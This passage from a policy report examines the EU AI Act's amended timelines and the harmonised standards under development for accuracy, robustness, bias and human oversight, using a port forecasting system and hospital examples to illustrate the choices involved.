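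| Staff knowledge of AI | Organisations must aim for a sufficient level | Organisations must support its development but need not guarantee a level |
| Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Providers of high-risk systems may use them | Other providers and deployers may too, if strictly necessary |
| AI that creates sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

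The law also changed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception matters for the port's forecasts, which are meant to reduce waiting but could put a ship aground if they were wrong. If shipping were on the list, a provider that looked only at the intended purpose might wrongly conclude that the forecasts were not a safety component.

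The rules for older systems may matter more to patients than the new dates. The high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system that is already on the market when the duties start, unless its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that this exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A company that first sells a sepsis alert in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it to private hospitals for years without meeting these duties. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

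This rule spares companies from redesigning products they have already sold. But it does not account for changes in patients or their treatment, and it discourages major updates because they would make the new duties apply.

### Research funding for the same policy

The EU also pays for research into how to meet its principles. THEMIS 5.0 is part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), published by HaDEA, the agency that manages part of the programme, describes six related projects. FAITH is developing an assessment framework that it plans to test in seven fields, including transport and healthcare. TRUMAN works on protecting AI from attacks on its security, privacy and fairness. HumAIne studies how people and AI can work together in healthcare, farming and industry.

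These projects could help a hospital carry out the checks the Act requires. They could also help the port, which has no such duty but still needs to know whether its system works. The agency's summaries describe aims rather than results, so they are not evidence that the tools improve decisions.

The Commission's strategy for AI in science, adopted in October 2025, mainly encourages the use of AI. It set up a pilot called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) to bring together computing power, data, expertise and funding. The plans included €600 million from Horizon Europe to give scientists access to computing and €58 million for research and training networks. The Commission also aims to double Horizon Europe's annual spending on AI to more than €3 billion.

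The strategy serves the same policy as the AI Act, which is meant to increase the use of AI as well as limit its harms. But because of the Act's research exemption, EU science policy has to encourage reliable work mainly through funding and guidance. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in 2024, hold researchers responsible for their results and ask them to disclose substantial use of AI.

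TURING, another of the six projects, builds generative models that follow the laws of physics, for use in areas such as nuclear energy and weather forecasting. This could prevent some physically impossible results, although a physically possible forecast can still be wrong.

### Ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger accused the 2019 guidelines of "ethics washing", a term critics use for ethical language that makes an organisation look responsible without changing what it does. He also complained that the expert group had dropped its "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

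The AI Act addresses much of this criticism. It bans nine practices, including some forms of social scoring, which was among the proposed red lines. A company that breaches the duties for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is whichever is lower.

The answer is incomplete because providers classify their own systems and, for most listed uses, also assess them. A company could still call its system trustworthy based on a weak assessment that no outsider has read. Whether the law prevents this will depend on how often authorities inspect the documents, and they cannot enforce the duties for listed uses until December 2027.

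### Too much regulation or too little?

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gave the EU more time but made mostly cosmetic changes. The new dates support part of this argument, because postponing the duties doesn't reduce them.

Defenders can reply that most AI systems are outside the high-risk category and that a careful provider would carry out many of the duties anyway. The Omnibus also simplified documentation for smaller companies. According to the Omnibus, compliance has been harder than expected because of missing standards and authorities rather than the requirements themselves. Nobody can yet measure the full cost or benefit of duties that have not started.

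Others worry more about weak enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

### Machinery and workers

Trade unions object most strongly to the change for machinery. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, imagine a forklift with AI designed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, and the AI fails to recognise him. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the AI. The AI Act would have required logs for such a system, but the future machinery rules do not yet exist.

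The change is officially meant to avoid duplication, since both laws would have applied to the same machine. The Commission must add requirements that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties for other products begin. Workers have therefore not lost any protection already in force. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also requires outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning.

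Ståhl and Romani reply that nobody knows exactly how the Commission will transfer each safeguard, and that technical standards cannot create protections missing from the law. The wording of the Omnibus gives them some support. It lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules must reflect, including the requirements for logs, human oversight and incident reports, but omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent overseers and inform workers.

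Suppose the port buys container carriers with AI emergency brakes. If the Commission transfers only what the Omnibus lists, the manufacturer will have to build carriers that keep logs and that people can oversee. But no AI-specific rule will require the port to tell its dock workers about the AI or choose a competent person to oversee it. General workplace safety law will still apply.

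## Can European standards make the legal requirements measurable?

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but Article 15 contains no metrics or acceptance thresholds, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness*. It leaves measurement methods to later work by the Commission and others. Two makers of triage programs could each choose a test that their own product does well on, then declare the product appropriate. The EU is relying on technical standards to limit the choice of tests.

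### How a technical standard gains legal force

European standards are voluntary. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested, and it gains legal effect when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers that follow it then benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a standard on logs, for example, would not help a provider show that its system is accurate. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that the presumption shifts the burden of proof. The provider can refer to a shared method instead of justifying every detail of its own, although it still has to obey the law.

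Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. In 2021 they set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in which experts from national delegations draft the text. Small differences in wording have legal consequences. If a robustness standard states that providers "shall" report results for bad weather, they must do so to claim that they follow the standard, whereas "should" makes reporting optional. An annex links the standard's requirements to articles of the law. National standards bodies then comment on the draft in a public enquiry and normally vote on the final version.

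Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers, but they do not draft the standards or vote on them. The Commission reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to cite it.

### One standard in force and the rest in draft

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists most of the planned set. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

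| Subject | Standard | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | 15 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 |
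| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 |

In late 2025 the committee planned prEN 18229 in two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other on accuracy and robustness. It has since divided the work into five parts. The German standards body DIN opened a consultation on the human oversight draft in August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN registered the separate robustness project that same month, so the part that matters most to a port operating during a storm may be among the last to appear.

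The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. European Parliament Research gives the next deadline as August 2025, but a timeline from the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Most of the standards were unfinished on both dates. The delay is partly due to the difficulty of testing AI. Standards normally describe tests that independent laboratories can repeat with the same result, but the same AI model can give different outputs for the same input, and researchers still disagree about how to measure properties such as bias.

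In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active. They also allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote when the public enquiry went well. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee leaves comments from the enquiry until the next version. If a hospital engineer pointed out that a robustness test ignored missing data, the committee could still publish the test unchanged. Providers could then rely on it until the revision, unless the Commission refused to cite it.

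The first standard in the set, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. The Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires, including governance, documentation and control of an AI system throughout its life. That scope is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests with the claim "This standard changes everything." Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers the organisation rather than the product, so a provider that follows it still has no agreed way to show that its product is accurate enough.

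Little time remains to finish the other standards. ETUC reports that in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other support were available. The law that followed set fixed dates instead, so the duties for listed uses begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

### How specific should a robustness standard be?

Europe has already adopted one international document on the robustness of neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues report that the document defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances and gives only an overview of assessment methods. They argue that a provider can test robustness only after deciding which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand.

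The answers depend on the use, the data and the model. A video filter for children should let through as few harmful videos as possible, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms from a shoplifting detector if the detector catches most thieves. Software that reads CT scans has to cope with different scanners and radiation doses, while a program that reads text has to cope with typing errors. Design choices in the model can improve one property while worsening another. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique for training neural networks, can make a model more accurate but easier to fool deliberately.

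Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose a system with several layers:

1. General standards define shared principles and terms.
2. Standards for each field identify its main risks, show where they arise in a system's life and guide the choice of tests.
3. A public repository collects methods, benchmarks and lessons from supervised trials, and providers can propose additions.

A repository could keep up with new models better than a standard that takes years to revise. But providers would have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass, so independent reviewers would have to check the entries. The scheme is only a proposal, and there is no evidence yet that it would make assessments more consistent.

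Bisconti and Galisai argue for relying more on general rules. They agree that a general standard cannot set thresholds, because a rate of missed cases that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. But it can specify the test method. For example, it could require providers to test a model under controlled conditions, vary those conditions in realistic ways and report how much the results change. Hospitals and railways could then use the same tests with different thresholds, and assessors could compare results without learning a new method for every product.

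There is also a practical argument for starting with general rules, because JTC 21 took more than three years from the Commission's request to publish one standard and is unlikely to produce dozens of specialised ones by 2028. Fields with few customers might never get their own. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis, since Bisconti and Galisai also want separate profiles for each sector. It would make sense to finish the general testing rules first and then write profiles for the fields where errors do the most harm.

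### Which choices a standard could settle for the port

The port's forecasting system is not high-risk under the AI Act, but the port could still ask its supplier to follow a robustness standard. The table lists who might make each choice.

| Choice | Example | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How to report results | Number of ships, number of errors and uncertainty for each condition | A general standard |
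| How to make a fair comparison | The same model and the same ships, with and without missing position data | A general standard |
| What counts as a storm | Wind above a stated speed | A standard for ports |
| Which disturbances to test | Storms, lost signals and unfamiliar ship types, plus local hazards such as ice | A standard for ports, with additions by each port |
| Which performance must hold up | Accuracy at ordinary berths and at deep ones | The provider and the port |
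| How many errors are acceptable | At most 20% at ordinary berths, but 0.5% at deep ones | The port, from its costs |

The definition of a storm shows why the provider should not make every choice. Storms affect one day in ten, and the model is right about 78% of ships on those days. Suppose another three days in ten have strong winds that fall short of a storm, and the model is right about 86% of ships on them. If the provider counts all four days as stormy, storm accuracy becomes

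(0.1 × 78% + 0.3 × 86%) ÷ 0.4 = 84%.

A model that failed a requirement of 80% would now pass it, although its forecasts had not changed. A standard that fixed the wind speed would prevent this.

A single accuracy threshold for all of Europe would be a mistake. The port can accept errors on 20% of ships at ordinary berths, where a wrong forecast costs it €5,000. At a ferry port where each wrong forecast strands passengers and costs €20,000, accepting the same average loss per ship would allow errors on only 5%. A European minimum accuracy of 80%, which would suit the first port, would be far too low for the ferry port.

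The supplier may not know either port's costs. It can measure how the model performs in each condition, but each port has to decide whether that is good enough. A standard that required suppliers to publish separate results for storms would help both ports, even if it set no pass mark.

### Self-certification and emotion recognition

For some systems, the standards also determine who may carry out the assessment. Suppose a company sells software to shops for inferring customers' emotions from their faces. Emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses listed in the AI Act, so the company needs a notified body unless it fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Only the quality management standard is in force, so the company cannot yet rely on harmonised standards to carry out its own assessment.

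Self-certification does not require anyone outside the provider to run the software. The provider first checks that its quality management system meets Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to decide whether the product meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the product match that documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

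Standards could make this process stricter by specifying how to test the software on different age groups or in poor light, but they might still not establish that it recognises emotions. Developers often train such software on photographs that other people have labelled "happy" or "angry", so its measured accuracy is how often it agrees with those labels. If the software matches 85% of the labels, but only 60% of the labels match what the people in the photographs felt, it could be right about their feelings anywhere from 45% to 75% of the time. Making the software more robust to poor light would not correct the labels. An assessor would also need to ask for evidence of construct validity.

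### When is it still the system that passed?

A certificate or test report describes a particular system, but providers update their software and sell copies to customers who use them in different conditions. This raises what Ferrario calls the problem of identity, which is deciding whether the updated versions and copies are still the same system. Ferrario answers it by comparing their function, trustworthiness profile and trustworthiness level.

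Ferrario's criteria can count two identical models as different systems. For example, a neighbouring port might install an exact copy of the forecasting model but have more violent storms. If the model were right about only 65% of ships in those storms, its level for ordinary berths would fall from "acceptable" to "needs review", and the two ports would have different systems. Conversely, the first port would still have the same system if it replaced its model with a completely new one that had the same function, profile and level.

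Engineers would find that odd, since they usually identify software by its version number. After an accident, investigators need to know exactly which version was running. But a port deciding whether to rely on an old assessment needs to know whether the assessment's conclusion still holds, and Ferrario's criteria address that question more directly. The legal test of "substantial modification" concerns changes to a system, so installing an unchanged copy in a second hospital would not normally trigger a new conformity assessment, even though the system may perform differently there. Epic's sepsis model, for example, did much worse in Michigan than in its developer's tests.

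The weakness of Ferrario's approach is that the answer depends on what people include in the profile. If the port's profile omits fairness, a new model that favours large shipping lines could count as the same system as a neutral one. A standard could reduce this freedom by setting a minimum profile for each type of use. It could also require providers to write down in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation, as Bisconti and Galisai propose. A provider would then find it harder to decide, after months of work on an update, that it was too small to test.

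### Are standards bodies deciding questions of rights?

The choice of a technical measure can determine who is harmed by errors. The port's delay warnings could be perfectly calibrated for every shipping line and still give punctual ships from small lines four times as many false alarms. If a standard on bias required calibration but not equal error rates, the committee of experts that wrote it would have settled a dispute about fairness. The same choice in software that screens job applicants could affect people's right to equal treatment.

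Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It argued that EU court rulings treat harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who writes them. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes. When the group requested some of this information, the Commission replied that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

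Copyright also keeps the standards from being freely available, as Tamponi and colleagues note. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft standard on human oversight, which is little for a software company but may deter a dock worker who wants to know what protection to expect.

The European Commission defended the process in its reply to the Ombudsman, arguing that elected legislators set the requirements and standards only supply technical detail. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they involve smaller companies and civil society. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after it is cited. Some outside groups take part, including the consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard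 Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

This defence works well for matters such as the format of a log, where experts know more than legislators and few people's interests conflict. It is weaker for fairness. When the law requires only that providers look for and correct harmful bias, several incompatible measures could meet that requirement, and the committee can choose between them. The Commission concedes that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. The small drafting groups of 2025 may also have made it harder for newcomers to influence the committee's choice.

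In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, wants standards to remain technical tools that do not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. It also calls for funding to help trade unions and civil society take part. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the experts' affiliations would let people see whose interests were represented when the standards committee chose a measure of bias, but it would not give that committee the authority to decide how many more false alarms one group should have to accept than another. A standard could instead require providers to report error rates for each group and let legislators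 decide what difference is acceptable.
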